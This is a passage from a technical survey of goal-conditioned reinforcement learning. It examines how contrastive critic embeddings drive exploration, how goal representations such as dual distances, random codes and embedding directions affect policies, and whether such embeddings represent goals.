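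This argument depends on rescaling, but the 2024 agent did not rescale its embeddings, so the updates above would leave its shared component unchanged. The agent's loss also included a penalty on generally high scores. The penalty could reduce the component instead, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Reaching the goal reverses the trend. The goal and the states on the way to it are now true futures of the same earlier state-action pairs, so the loss pulls their embeddings towards the embeddings of those pairs, and therefore towards one another. Bastankhah and colleagues have not proved in general that ψ-similarity rises along the whole route, but in their experiments successful trips left a path of high similarity from start to goal, which later trips followed. They describe the increase as slight on their project page.

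One experiment tested the fall in similarity with a neural-network agent that collected data by always moving in one compass direction. ψ-similarity was high everywhere at first, then fell along the paths the agent kept taking. Because the actor had no influence on the data, this separates the effect of repeated visits from the actor's preferences.

### Exploration without neural networks

To test whether exploration depends on how neural networks generalize, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the networks with a table that stores a separate 16-entry vector for each state. They initialized all the vectors close to one shared random vector and updated them with the contrastive loss. The agent knows where each action leads, so the embedding of the next state replaces φ(s,a), and the agent tends to move to the neighbouring state with the highest ψ-similarity.

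The experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the agent moves a stack of disks between three positions without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The states the agent visited most came to have the lowest ψ-similarity before it solved the puzzle and the highest afterward. The same pattern appeared with three, four and five disks.

Next, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the vectors with a table that stores one number for each pair of states, and trained it with the same loss. This agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low, probably because the loss only adjusts entries for future states that appear in the data. Until the agent reaches the goal, no update affects the goal's column, so visiting a state doesn't make that state less attractive to the agent. With vectors, every update to ψ(s) also changes its inner product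 with ψ(g).

They conclude that exploration comes from "low-rank representations", meaning vectors with few entries. The comparison supports the claim that vectors are needed, but not that they must be short, because it doesn't vary their length. Their own theorem assumes vectors with many entries, because independent random vectors are then nearly at right angles. The three-disk puzzle has only 27 states, so 16 entries is not a very tight limit there.

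The tabular agent behaves much like R-MAX, a classical exploration algorithm that treats every unfamiliar state as having the highest possible reward until experience shows otherwise. Unlike R-MAX, the agent has no separate rule for exploring.

Bastankhah and colleagues also gave the tabular agent an imaginary goal, a random vector that did not belong to any state in a four-room maze. The rooms' embeddings moved away from this vector in the order the agent visited the rooms. The agent eventually covered the whole maze. Once every state had a ψ-similarity near zero, it wandered at random.

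In 2024, by contrast, Liu and colleagues gave a neural-network agent an impossible goal in a maze, and it headed for the goal, got stuck and explored little. This may be because a neural encoder computes ψ(g) from the goal's coordinates, so positions near an unreachable goal may stay similar to it no matter how often the agent visits them.

The choice of data also affects the embeddings. In another version of the imaginary-goal test, two small patches of the maze started with embeddings at right angles to the goal vector. The single-goal agent avoided them and kept moving to more goal-like states, which pushed the embeddings of older rooms further from the goal. An agent that followed a new random goal vector in each episode did visit the patches. Its ψ-similarities never approached zero, and it often got trapped in small areas where the similarities remained slightly higher.

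In a related test, agents learned from data collected by another agent. They succeeded consistently when the collector was also a single-goal agent, but not when it was R-MAX or another classical exploration algorithm. An agent therefore doesn't have to collect its own data, but the data has to come from the kind of exploration a single-goal agent does.

### Irrelevant parts of the environment

In the worst case, an agent that rules out states one at a time must visit every state. Bastankhah and colleagues expected a neural network to avoid this, because lowering the ψ-similarity of one state should also lower it for similar states nearby. They compared the single-goal agent with random network distillation, which rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar states as well as for reaching the goal. The table shows how much of a four-room maze each agent visited in 300,000 steps.

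| Environment | Single goal | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maze | 90% | 82% |
| One room adds a random coordinate | 36% | 91% |
| Extra dimension the agent can move in but doesn't need | 40% | 65% |

With the random coordinate, every moment in that room looks new, and the agent with the novelty reward spent two to four times as much of each episode there. The single-goal agent explored the ordinary maze at least as widely but was less drawn to the additions. Its success rate in the ordinary maze was 98%, compared with 90% for the agent with the novelty reward, and the random coordinate lowered both rates by about 10%.

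These figures fit the proposed explanation but don't test it directly, because Bastankhah and colleagues measured where the agents went, not whether ψ-similarity fell in states the agents had never visited. The agent trained with the novelty reward also has a reason to keep exploring after it has found the goal.

### Changing the start, a patch and a room

If ψ-similarity acts as a reward, changing the similarity should change where the agent goes. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this with neural-network agents in two-dimensional mazes.

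The first experiment moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal at several points during training. The agent went to the nearest region of high ψ-similarity, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal. An agent with accurate values for the goal would have taken the shorter path. The behaviour fits the theory, but only the starting position changed, so the result doesn't establish that ψ-similarity caused it. The similarity and the behaviour could both depend on something else the critic had learned.

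In their next experiment, which used the four-room maze, Bastankhah and colleagues set the embedding of every state in a small patch of the top-right room to the goal's embedding, ψ(g), and kept it there during training. The agent visited that room far more than an unaltered agent did. Even in episodes where it reached the real goal, it often detoured through the patch.

They also gave every state in one room the embedding −ψ(g), which has the lowest possible ψ-similarity. The agent avoided the room during training and in later tests, and found other routes to the goal. The result was the same whether they altered the top-right or the bottom-left room. Bastankhah and colleagues suggest that this could keep an agent out of unsafe areas without a hand-designed penalty, but they call the experiments preliminary.

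The agent approached the states whose embeddings were fixed at ψ(g) and avoided those fixed at −ψ(g), so the sign of the embedding affected its route. The patch and the room together are better evidence of this than either is alone, because fixing the embeddings of some states could disturb training and change the route whatever values the researchers chose.

In both cases, the alteration affects the agent through training. As in the 2022 method, the actor receives the goal state itself, not ψ(g). Once an altered patch has the goal's embedding, the critic learns to give higher scores to actions that lead to that patch, and the actor learns to take them. The agent therefore learned to avoid the room while the alteration was in place. Its behaviour at test time doesn't show that altering the embeddings of a fully trained agent would redirect it.

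The patch result also doesn't match the theory exactly, because the agent often left the patch and continued to the goal. Every state in the patch has a ψ-similarity of 1, the same as the goal. If ψ-similarity were the only reward, an agent that could stay in the patch would gain nothing by leaving, and would lose some reward on the way to the goal. Something else must also influence the agent, perhaps the randomness in its actions or the critic's direct training on the goal as a true future.

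In the tabular version, Bastankhah and colleagues also changed the goal embedding. They added the embeddings of two goals and rescaled the sum to length 1. An agent following this combined vector reached the two goals about equally often, and in many episodes it visited both. When they gave it only the right-hand goal, its route didn't pass through the other one, so the maze's layout alone doesn't explain the visits to both.

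All of these interventions used a single algorithm in small mazes. Bastankhah and colleagues report the results mostly as maps of where the agent went, without figures for how often it entered the patch or the forbidden room. The maps show the direction of each effect more clearly than its size or reliability, so they are good evidence that ψ-similarity influences the agent, but not that it controls the agent precisely. For the task of moving a block between bins, they report only observations. The robot's hand moved towards regions of high ψ-similarity, which then lost their similarity, as in the mazes, but nobody altered the embeddings to test whether ψ-similarity caused the movement.

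### Exploration with temporal embeddings in 2026

Contrastive embeddings can also drive exploration when the agent has no goal. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents C-TeC, which trains φ(s,a) and ψ with the usual contrastive loss. For each state and action in a trajectory, C-TeC picks a later state s_f and gives the agent a reward of ‖φ(s,a) − ψ(s_f)‖. The reward is high when s_f was an unlikely future under the critic.

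With a perfect critic, the average reward is, up to a constant,

−E[log (p(s_f | s,a) / p(s_f))].

The average reward is largest when futures from the agent's current position have the same distribution as futures across the whole dataset. Suppose a junction leads to two rooms, and the agent has entered each equally often and stays in whichever room it enters. If we ignore the time spent at the junction, futures from there have the same distribution as those in the data, so the average reward is 0. Inside a room, the agent's future state is in that room with probability 1, compared with 1/2 across the data, so the reward is −log 2 ≈ −0.69.

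The agent therefore tends to move toward places from which it could end up in many different familiar states. If it started waiting at the junction, its future there would become predictable and the reward would fall. In a simplified analysis, Mohamed and colleagues found no easily reachable point at which the agent's behaviour would stop changing.

With a simulated ant, humanoid and robot arm, C-TeC visited more states than three earlier exploration methods. The humanoid learned to escape a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which it didn't learn with any of the other methods. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft, C-TeC unlocked more achievements than the other exploration methods tested there.

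Mohamed and colleagues also compared C-TeC with ETD, which rewards an agent for moving far, in learned temporal distance, from the states it has already visited in the episode. ETD uses a metric residual network, so its distances obey the triangle inequality. The two methods did about equally well in an ant maze. C-TeC did better in the survival game Crafter and with the humanoid, although its humanoid results varied more. ETD did better with the robot arm. This kind of exploration therefore does not require the triangle inequality, although it may help on some tasks.

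C-TeC, like the single-goal agent, became less effective when its factorized critic was replaced with a monolithic one. C-TeC has no ψ(g), so similarity to a goal can't explain the factorized critic's advantage there. Separate embeddings may help exploration in more than one way.

Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, gave an agent waypoints on the way to a distant goal. Their method, C-Slerp, keeps all embeddings at length 1 and learns a rotation R, so that ψ(s)·Rψ(w) is high when w is a likely future of s. It then plans as follows:

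1. For a plan with K waypoints, and therefore K + 1 legs, compute ψ(s)·Rᴷ⁺¹ψ(g). A higher value makes the method more likely to choose that K.
2. Divide the arc between ψ(s) and Rᴷ⁺¹ψ(g) into K + 1 equal parts.
3. Undo one rotation for each leg up to a given waypoint. This gives the centre of the distribution from which the method draws that waypoint's embedding.
4. Send the agent to the farthest waypoint that the critic rates as reachable, then plan again after a fixed number of steps.

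This supplies the rotation for every leg that the interpolation formula of Eysenbach and colleagues lacked.

Park and colleagues tested C-Slerp in two ant mazes, using the most distant location as the only goal throughout training. C-Slerp had the highest success rate in both. Of the five other methods, only ordinary contrastive RL and L3P, which plans over a graph of landmarks, ever reached the goal. Contrastive RL's success extends the 2024 finding to a walking robot in a large maze, and C-Slerp's higher success rate suggests that waypoints improve exploration further.

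Waypoints mattered more in a task where the agent had to build a tower of eight cubes. Two exploration methods that reward novelty or surprise never succeeded in a billion steps. C-Slerp learned the task, but versions with a fixed number of waypoints made little progress. One of these had no waypoints and always gave the policy ψ(g), so following the final goal's embedding was not enough for a task this long.

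## Replacing the goal embedding given to the policy

When Bastankhah and colleagues altered a critic's embeddings, the actor still received the goal itself, so the changes could affect the actor only through training. Other agents give the actor an embedding of the goal instead. Researchers can then swap that embedding for another, leave the rest of the agent unchanged, and measure how much the policy depends on what the embedding contains.

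### A goal as a list of distances

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, proposed describing a goal by how far it is from every state. If the environment has K states, the dual representation of g is the list

[d*(s₁,g), d*(s₂,g), …, d*(s_K,g)],

where d*(s,g) is the successor distance converted to steps, which in a deterministic environment is the length of the shortest route. In the one-way cycle, the dual representation of goal B is (1, 0, 2), which is column B of the table of steps. The list depends only on how the agent can move, so it stays the same if someone changes how the states look or how a sensor encodes them.

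Park and colleagues proved that this list is sufficient, meaning that some optimal policy needs only the current state and the list. The proof constructs such a policy. For each action, the policy averages γᵈ over the possible next states, where d is the next state's entry in the list, then takes the action with the highest average. In a deterministic environment, the policy moves to the neighbour with the smallest entry.

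The theorem shows that the list keeps all the information the policy needs, but the raw goal state does too, since nothing has been removed from it. The rule in the proof also requires knowing where each action leads, which a policy network has to learn from data. Any advantage over the raw goal must therefore come from what the list leaves out or from how it represents the rest.

One theorem concerns noise in observations. Suppose the agent observes images, each image belongs to exactly one underlying state, and the agent succeeds if it reaches the state shown in the goal image. Then two photographs of the same arrangement of objects under different lighting have the same dual representation, because any given state is equally far from both.

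Park and colleagues tested the effect of a representation's form alone using Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches that button and its neighbours on or off. They represented each position by its exact distances from 64 random positions. In this puzzle, the full list of distances contains the same information as the raw position, but an agent given the distances learned faster and solved more puzzles. However, the researchers replaced both the goal and the current state with distances, so it is unclear which replacement helped.

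### Learning the embedding

In most environments nobody knows the distances, and the list would be far too long to use. Park and colleagues therefore train a factorized critic, φ(s)·ψ(g), with goal-conditioned IQL and use its goal embedding to approximate the list. The vector ψ(g) has 256 entries (64 in the point mazes). Its dot product with φ(s) gives the estimated value of any state s for reaching g, although the entries themselves are not distances. A second algorithm then trains a policy that receives ψ(g) instead of g, without adjusting ψ. If this algorithm has its own critic, that critic also receives ψ(g).

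They tested three such algorithms on 13 OGBench tasks with state inputs: GCIVL, contrastive RL, and an imitation method based on flow matching, a technique for generating samples from complicated distributions. Average success rose from 34% to 41% with GCIVL, from 33% to 39% with contrastive RL, and from 20% to 23% with imitation. Averaging the published success rates separately for two groups of tasks shows where the gains come from. The navigation group includes one task in which an ant dribbles a ball.

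| Policy learned by | Navigation, raw goal | Navigation, dual | Manipulation, raw goal | Manipulation, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 37 | 36 | 30 | 50 |
| Contrastive RL | 46 | 46 | 11 | 27 |
| Flow-based imitation | 28 | 31 | 8 | 11 |

The dual embedding had the best average of the six goal representations tested with GCIVL and contrastive RL. With both methods, the whole improvement came from the tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. GCIVL's navigation average combines a rise from 16% to 28% in the large ant maze with a fall from 47% to 31% in dribbling. With imitation, TRA's contrastive embedding did as well as the dual embedding.

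When both states and goals were images, the dual embedding raised GCIVL's success rate from 26% to 40% in the large ant maze, but lowered it from 65% to zero on a puzzle with a four-by-four grid of buttons. Every other learned goal representation also scored zero on that puzzle. A policy with raw goals normally stacks the two images before processing them, which makes it easy to compare them pixel by pixel. Embedding the goal alone prevents this comparison. When Park and colleagues gave a raw-goal policy separate encoders for the two images, its success rate also fell to zero, so the failure seems to come from encoding the goal separately from the state, whatever the embedding contains.

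The dual embedding was more robust than the raw goal when random errors were added to the goals at evaluation in three environments. This result is only loosely related to the theorem, which covers only noise that leaves the underlying state unchanged, because an error in a goal's coordinates can turn it into a different goal.

The factorized critic could also train the policy directly, without a second critic. This raised the success rate from 28% to 58% in the large ant maze but lowered it on the other five tasks tested (from 71% to 50% in the scene with several objects). Park and colleagues suggest that an inner product is flexible enough to produce a good goal embedding but not to guide control. Their example is an ant maze, where the goal embedding needs only a position while control needs every joint angle, but the large ant maze is the one task where direct training did better.

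### Exact, corrupted and random goal codes

If a goal embedding is useful because it contains distances, more accurate distances should help the agent more. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this in September 2026. They worked in mazes, where a program can compute shortest paths, and replaced the learned dual embedding with exact distances from up to 256 landmark positions to the goal. The rest of the agent and its training stayed the same. (The distances are exact for the maze's cells. They ignore the robot's joints and speed, so they only approximate the number of steps an ant or humanoid needs.)

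The table shows success rates, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference. A seed is one independent training run.

| Maze and learner | Learned | Exact | Exact minus learned | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium, GCIVL | 70.9 | 62.7 | −8.2 (−15.6 to −0.7) | 5 |
| Point, large, GCIVL | 46.4 | 46.3 | −0.1 (−10.7 to 10.5) | 5 |
| Ant, medium, GCIVL | 76.5 | 68.4 | −8.0 (−17.2 to 1.1) | 5 |
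| Ant, large, GCIVL | 32.2 | 30.0 | −2.2 (−11.3 to 6.9) | 8 |
| Humanoid, medium, GCIVL | 27.8 | 34.2 | 6.4 (1.5 to 11.4) | 5 |
| Point, medium, contrastive | 37.8 | 57.4 | 19.5 (5.4 to 33.7) | 5 |
| Point, large, contrastive | 35.4 | 43.0 | 7.6 (−18.8 to 34.1) | 5 and 4 |
| Ant, medium, contrastive | 94.6 | 92.5 | −2.1 (−13.8 to 9.7) | 2 |
| Ant, large, contrastive | 82.2 | 80.8 | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.2) | 8 |

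The interval includes zero in six of the nine comparisons. In the other three, exact distances did better for the humanoid with GCIVL and for the point in the medium maze with contrastive RL, but worse for the point in the medium maze with GCIVL. Many of the intervals are too wide to rule out a difference of 10 points or more, so the table is stronger evidence that exact distances don't help consistently than that they don't help at all.

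The learned embedding might already be accurate enough for further accuracy not to matter. To check this, Sakib and colleagues made the exact distances worse. They added fixed random errors either to all the distances or only to the longest quarter. They then measured how much of the geometry was left by estimating the distance from s to g as

the minimum over landmarks aᵢ of [d(aᵢ,s) + ψᵢ(g)],

where ψᵢ(g) is the possibly corrupted distance from landmark i to the goal. This is the length of the shortest route that passes through a landmark. With exact distances and a landmark in every cell, the estimate is correct.

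The largest errors in the long distances left the order of nearby goals almost intact (a rank correlation of 0.997 with the true distances) but partly reversed the order of distant ones (−0.41). With these errors, success in the large ant maze fell by only 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 with contrastive RL. Across all 16 combinations of error type, error size and learner in that maze, the average success rate stayed within 7.6 points of the rate with exact distances, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero. Larger errors didn't consistently reduce success more. Sakib and colleagues don't claim that the errors had no effect, because several intervals extend beyond the five-point tolerance they had set in advance.

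The large point maze with contrastive RL may be an exception. Success was 43% with exact distances and between 15% and 32% with corrupted ones. But the runs with exact distances varied widely (a standard deviation of 17.6 points over four seeds), and each corrupted version had only two seeds, so Sakib and colleagues draw no conclusion from this result.

In their most extreme test, they replaced the distances with a list of random numbers for each maze cell, which identified the goal's cell but contained no information about its location. In the large ant maze with GCIVL, the success rate was 31.9% with random codes, 30.0% with exact distances and 32.2% with the learned embedding. The confidence interval for random codes minus exact distances runs from −4.9 to 8.8 percentage points.

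The same agent succeeded in 15.7% of attempts when it received the raw goal. Replacing the raw goal helped, but a random code was enough to get the benefit. One possible reason is that the raw goal includes the ant's target posture as well as its position, while a code for the maze cell leaves the posture out. Another is that a network can tell two cells apart more easily from hundreds of numbers than from two coordinates. The improvement that Park and colleagues found in this maze (from 16% to 28%) is therefore not evidence that the policy uses the distances in its goal embedding.

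In both learners, the code was an input to further networks that could learn how to use it. GCIVL's actor and critic and the contrastive actor each joined the code to the state and passed the result through several layers. The contrastive critic passed the code through a new goal encoder before taking the inner product, which was not corrupted. Training could therefore give every cell a suitable embedding even when its code was random, so the result does not show that the geometry inside a critic is unimportant.

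Sakib and colleagues found that a small network could recover distances almost perfectly from the goal's raw coordinates, or from a random transformation of them. A maze position determines all its distances, so any code that identifies the position contains them indirectly. They therefore measured quality with the landmark formula instead of a trained network.

The choice of test goals probably also helps the random codes. The training data consist of long trips through the maze, so the cells containing the test goals most likely served as goals in training. A random code for a cell that was never a training goal would give the policy no useful information, just as one-hot labels did not help with unseen goals in the 2015 experiments. Distances would still relate the new goal to goals seen in training, so they could matter more for unseen goals, which this experiment does not test.

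### Encoding the agent's own position

Sakib and colleagues then attached the same kinds of code to the agent's current state. In the large ant maze with GCIVL, a random code for the agent's cell raised the success rate to about 71%. Exact distances gave 65%, and adding large errors to them raised this to as much as 84%. The network apparently benefited from a clearer signal of the agent's position, and exact distances were not the best way to provide it. With contrastive RL, adding exact distances to the state raised success in this maze from 81% to 90%.

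These codes require a map of the maze. Position features give a similar benefit using only the agent's coordinates, x and y. They are

sin(2π(b₁x + b₂y)) and cos(2π(b₁x + b₂y))

for 128 randomly chosen pairs (b₁, b₂), which add 256 numbers to the state. Each pair defines a wave across the maze, and its sine and cosine show where on the wave the agent is. Adding these features raised GCIVL's success rate with the learned goal embedding from 32.2% to 83.9%. In the medium humanoid maze, success roughly doubled.

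The position features also worked with raw goals, raising success from 15.7% to 71.0%. With these features, the learned goal embedding scored 12.9 points higher than the raw goal (95% interval 9.0 to 16.9). This doesn't show that the gain comes from distances, because the embedding wasn't compared with a random code here.

It isn't clear why position features help so much. Doubling the width of the actor's layers made no difference, so a larger network alone doesn't explain the gain. Rescaling the coordinates to the same range as the other inputs lowered success from 32.2% to 7.1%. Sakib and colleagues attribute the gain to making positions easier to distinguish, but the longest waves they tried, about eight maze cells from peak to peak, worked best, and the shortest worked worst. Long waves give neighbouring cells similar codes, so encoding which cells are close together seems to help too.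 However, that makes the success of random codes hard to explain.

How the network combines the goal code with the state also matters. Instead of joining them, Sakib and colleagues tried cross-attention, in which the network uses the current state to weight each entry of the goal code separately. Using cross-attention in both the actor and the critic raised success in the large ant maze from 30.0% to 63.2% when the goal code consisted of exact distances, but only from 32.2% to 36.1% when it was the learned embedding.

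This is a substantial exception to the finding that exact distances don't help, although their accuracy may not be the reason. Each exact distance refers to a particular landmark, so the attention mechanism can select individual landmarks, whereas single entries of the learned embedding have no such meaning. The network also did not appear to compute shortest paths, since it gave most weight to landmarks near the goal rather than those on the way. Cross-attention may help partly by giving the network another way to encode the agent's position, since it added much less when the state already had a position code (8.9 points, with an interval that includes zero).

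All these results come from navigation tasks with state inputs. None of the changes helped in the point mazes, where coordinates already make up half of the four-number state. Cross-attention did slightly worse than joining the inputs on one manipulation task and did not help on another. Sakib and colleagues did not test exact or random goal codes on manipulation, where Park and colleagues' embedding helped most, so its gains there may still depend on the distances.

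### Enough for the value, too little for the action

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a different weakness in critic-derived embeddings on manipulation tasks. It studies HIQL, in which one policy picks an intermediate goal and passes it to a second policy as ψ(s,g), an embedding of the current state and the goal. HIQL learns this embedding by training the value function.

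One experiment on cube-moving tasks replaced the first policy with perfect intermediate goals, so only the second policy could fail. The second policy still often failed when its goal embedding came from the critic, but did much better when the embedding was trained together with the policy. The critic seemed sound, since its values reliably increased along the optimal route.

For example, suppose the agent can move one step left or right on a line of whole numbers. The optimal value depends only on the distance |s − g|, so an encoder that outputs this distance keeps everything the critic needs. But a goal one step to the left then has the same embedding as a goal one step to the right, so the embedding doesn't indicate which way the agent should move.

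Hyeon and colleagues define how much an embedding Z loses for action as

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, Z).

This conditional mutual information, Δ_A, is how much more we would learn about the optimal action A from the goal G if we already knew the state S and the embedding. If Δ_A is zero, the embedding is action-sufficient. The corresponding loss for the value, Δ_V, replaces A with the optimal value V. Suppose the goal on the line is equally likely to be one step to the left or one step to the right. With the distance as the embedding, Δ_V is 0 but Δ_A is 1 bit, which is all the information needed to choose between left and right.

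If an embedding loses nothing for the value, then

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V).

The first term measures how much the right action still depends on the goal once the value is known. It is large when many goals are equally far away in different directions. The second term measures how much of this dependence the embedding captures. A critic is trained to predict the value accurately, which does not require the second term to be large.

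This is consistent with Park and colleagues' sufficiency theorem. Their list contains the distance to the goal from every state, so the policy can compare the entries for the states on either side of the agent. The embedding |s − g| keeps only the entry for the agent's current state. Hyeon and colleagues object that an embedding of the goal alone keeps too much information. If it gives exact values from every state, it has to distinguish all goals, even those that differ only in details that don't affect the right action. Their proof assumes that two different observations are always different goals. The theorem on noise instead assumes that images of the same underlying state are the same goal, so the dual representation can discard some of those details.

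They then computed both losses exactly in a four-by-four grid world with an agent and two cubes for it to carry. In the table, "offsets" are the displacements from the agent to the cube and from the cube to its target.

| What the embedding keeps about the goal | Loss for value, Δ_V | Loss for action, Δ_A |
|---|---|---|
| Full offsets | 0 | 0 |
| Signs of the offsets only | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Lengths of the offsets only | 0 | 0.08 |
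| Optimal value only | 0 | 0.23 |

The signs nearly always determine the next action, even though they don't encode distance. Across these and 2,000 randomly constructed embeddings, success depended much more on Δ_A than on Δ_V. This is partly a result of the test's design, because for each embedding the agent followed the average of the optimal actions for all goals with the same code, and Δ_A measures how much those actions differ.

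To fix this, they train ψ(s,g) together with the policy that acts on it, so that the embedding captures whatever helps predict good actions. They prove that Δ_A is at most the gap between the policy's prediction loss and the lowest possible loss, so a policy that predicts optimal actions nearly as well as possible has a nearly action-sufficient embedding. The theorem assumes that the data come from an optimal policy. Offline training only approximates this by giving more weight to better actions.

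The table shows success rates for HIQL with the two embeddings, next to goal-conditioned IQL, which has no intermediate goals.

| Task | Embedding from critic | Embedding from policy | Goal-conditioned IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26 | 42 | 69 |
| Three cubes | 16 | 41 | 30 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Scene with several objects | 56 | 78 | 53 |
| Cubes, from images | 5 | 53 | 1 |
| Scene, from images | 23 | 53 | 10 |

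Training the embedding with the policy helped on every task. But with two cubes, goal-conditioned IQL did much better than either version of HIQL, so on an easier task the hierarchy may hurt performance more than a good embedding helps. Passing on the raw intermediate goal keeps all the information about actions, but succeeded in only 27% of attempts with two cubes and 23% with three. The first policy has to predict whatever it passes on, and a raw goal contains many details that are hard to predict and irrelevant to the next action.

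### Conditioning on a direction in embedding space

A policy can also receive the goal relative to where it is now. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, made this change to contrastive RL. Suppose the goal lies behind a wall. In raw coordinates, the direction to the goal points through the wall, but the critic's embeddings may have learned the route around it. Their method, DCP, therefore gives the actor the difference between two embeddings,

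v = ψ(g) − ψ(s),

split into its direction (a vector of length 1 with 64 entries) and its length. Here ψ(s) encodes only the part of the state that the goal refers to, such as the position of the object to be moved. The actor still receives the full state as well.

While collecting data, DCP usually aims for a waypoint instead of the final goal. Every 25 steps, it draws 32 recently visited states and picks the one with the highest ψ-similarity to the goal (without rescaling the embeddings to length 1). At test time, the actor receives the direction to the final goal. The Direct-DCP variant also aims for the final goal during data collection, which separates the effect of the actor's input from the effect of the waypoints. The table shows success rates over five seeds on six of the nine tasks.

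| Task | Contrastive RL | Direct-DCP | DCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 4 | 74 | 55 |
| Robot arm, hard pushing | 29 | 69 | 48 |
| Ant, big maze | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Ant, maze with movable block | 46 | 20 | 43 |
| Ant, moving a ball | 23 | 21 | 13 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0 | 0 | 8 |

DCP had a higher average than contrastive RL on seven of the nine tasks. On the pushing tasks, most of the gain came from the actor's input, since Direct-DCP, which doesn't use waypoints, did even better. The waypoints helped where agents rarely reached the final goal early in training. Three of the five Direct-DCP runs with the movable block and four of the five with the humanoid never started learning. DCP's 8% with the humanoid is uncertain, with a 95% interval of almost 10 points either way. With the ball, aiming for waypoints did worse than aiming for the final goal.

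The extra inputs make DCP's actor larger, but a raw-goal actor with the same number of parameters reached only 5% on easy pushing. A remaining confound is that v contains ψ(s), which also gives the actor a new encoding of the agent's or object's position. Sakib and colleagues found that encoding the agent's position helped most in their mazes. Giving an actor ψ(s) alongside the raw goal would separate the effect of this encoding from that of the new goal input, but the comparisons don't include such an actor.

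Tests on trained actors show that they need the right direction to succeed. For a wheeled robot in a U-shaped maze, Swaminathan and colleagues reversed the direction and kept everything else the same, including its length. Success fell from 45.8% to 0.2%. In a puck-pushing task, it fell from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck often. Directions to the wrong goal also sharply reduced the wheeled robot's success. Unlike the alterations to the single-goal agent's critic, these changes act on a finished policy. Showing that a different direction leads the policy to a different place would also require counting how often it reached the goal that the substituted direction pointed to.

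DCP's embedding distances also matched path lengths better. In a U-shaped maze with a point agent, their rank correlation with true path length was 0.76, compared with 0.47 for contrastive RL. However, as in the tests with exact distances, better geometry did not by itself make the agent more successful. Success rates averaged over training were almost identical, at 0.847 for DCP and 0.846 for contrastive RL.

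Swaminathan and colleagues used the same kind of agent to test planning invariance directly. They replaced the final goal with a point halfway along the shortest route and compared the actor's actions before and after. The two actions had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. With a point equally far from the start but off the route, the average was −0.07. The actor moved broadly in the right direction in 95% of cases when given the halfway point, compared with 42% when given the point off the route. It therefore responded similarly to a distant goal and a waypoint on the route there, even though the waypoint's embedding was a different distance away.

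## What the cases share and whether the embeddings represent goals

In all seven cases, a critic encodes the state and the goal separately, then combines the two vectors to estimate how well placed the agent is to reach the goal. The cases differ in whose behaviour this estimate describes, what kind of new goal researchers tested, and whether anyone altered the embeddings to see the effect.

| Case | What the critic encodes | How it combines the vectors | Whose behaviour the value describes | New goals tested | Embeddings altered |
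|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal value function approximators | State; goal | Inner product, or a distance as an exponent of γ | The best policy for each goal | Unseen pairs; unseen goal states, including a whole room | No |
| Contrastive RL | State and action; goal | Inner product or Euclidean distance | The average policy in the data | More distant goals, in one maze | No |
| Quasimetric RL | State; goal (same encoder) | Interval quasimetric embedding | The best policy, if outcomes are certain | Unseen pairs | No |
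| Contrastive quasimetrics | State and action; goal | Metric residual network | CMD: the policy in the data. TMD: the best policy, in theory | Unseen pairs | No |
| Horizon generalization | State and action; goal | Quasimetric or Euclidean distance | The policy in the data | More distant goals | No, but a planner swapped the goal for a waypoint |
| Single-goal exploration | State and action; goal | Inner product | The agent's own earlier policies | None | Yes, mainly the embeddings of states |
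| Dual goal representations | State; goal | Inner product; a separate policy then receives ψ(g) | Roughly the best policy | Five test goals per maze, in cells the data probably cover | Yes, the goal code given to the policy |

Researchers altered embeddings in only two cases, and neither included a clear test on goal states kept out of training. The evidence about generalization therefore comes mostly from different agents than the evidence about representation.

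### Four tests

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses three criteria for whether part of a system represents something: Information, Use and Misrepresentation. It illustrates Misrepresentation with a network that should detect whether two things are the same but treats two different inputs as equal. This misrepresentation may help explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

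*Representation in large language models* (2025) applies similar ideas to Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A probe, a small network trained to read information from a larger one, can recover the state of the board from Othello-GPT's activations. Adding a vector that flips one tile in this internal board changes which moves Othello-GPT predicts.

Goals raise a further question, which is whose goal it is. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as cognitive states that combine with knowledge of the world to organize behaviour. They don't offer this as a test, but it suggests one. For a vector that supposedly represents a goal, the four tests are:

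- Recovery: someone can work out the desired state from the vector.
- Redirection: changing the vector so that it stands for another state sends the agent to that state.
- Error: the vector can be wrong, and the agent then pursues the wrong state.
- Ownership: the agent sets the goal itself, or at least keeps it once it has it.

### Recovering the desired state

Given a perfect critic, we can recover a goal g by finding the state with the highest value for it. With a contrastive critic, no state can score higher for g than g itself, because starting anywhere else can only delay the agent's arrival. With a quasimetric, the goal is the only state at distance zero. In the one-way cycle, the value for goal B is highest at B, where it is 1, compared with 0.5 at A and 0.25 at C.

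This method needs φ as well as ψ. In one exact factorization of the cycle, ψ(B) is a bare label, and in the other it is the full column of values, but both give the same peak. Single entries of the vectors mean little, because rotating every φ and ψ together mixes the entries but leaves all the inner products unchanged. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes a similar point about neural networks in general. The parts of a network that match the steps of an algorithm are usually not individual neurons and may appear only after a rotation.

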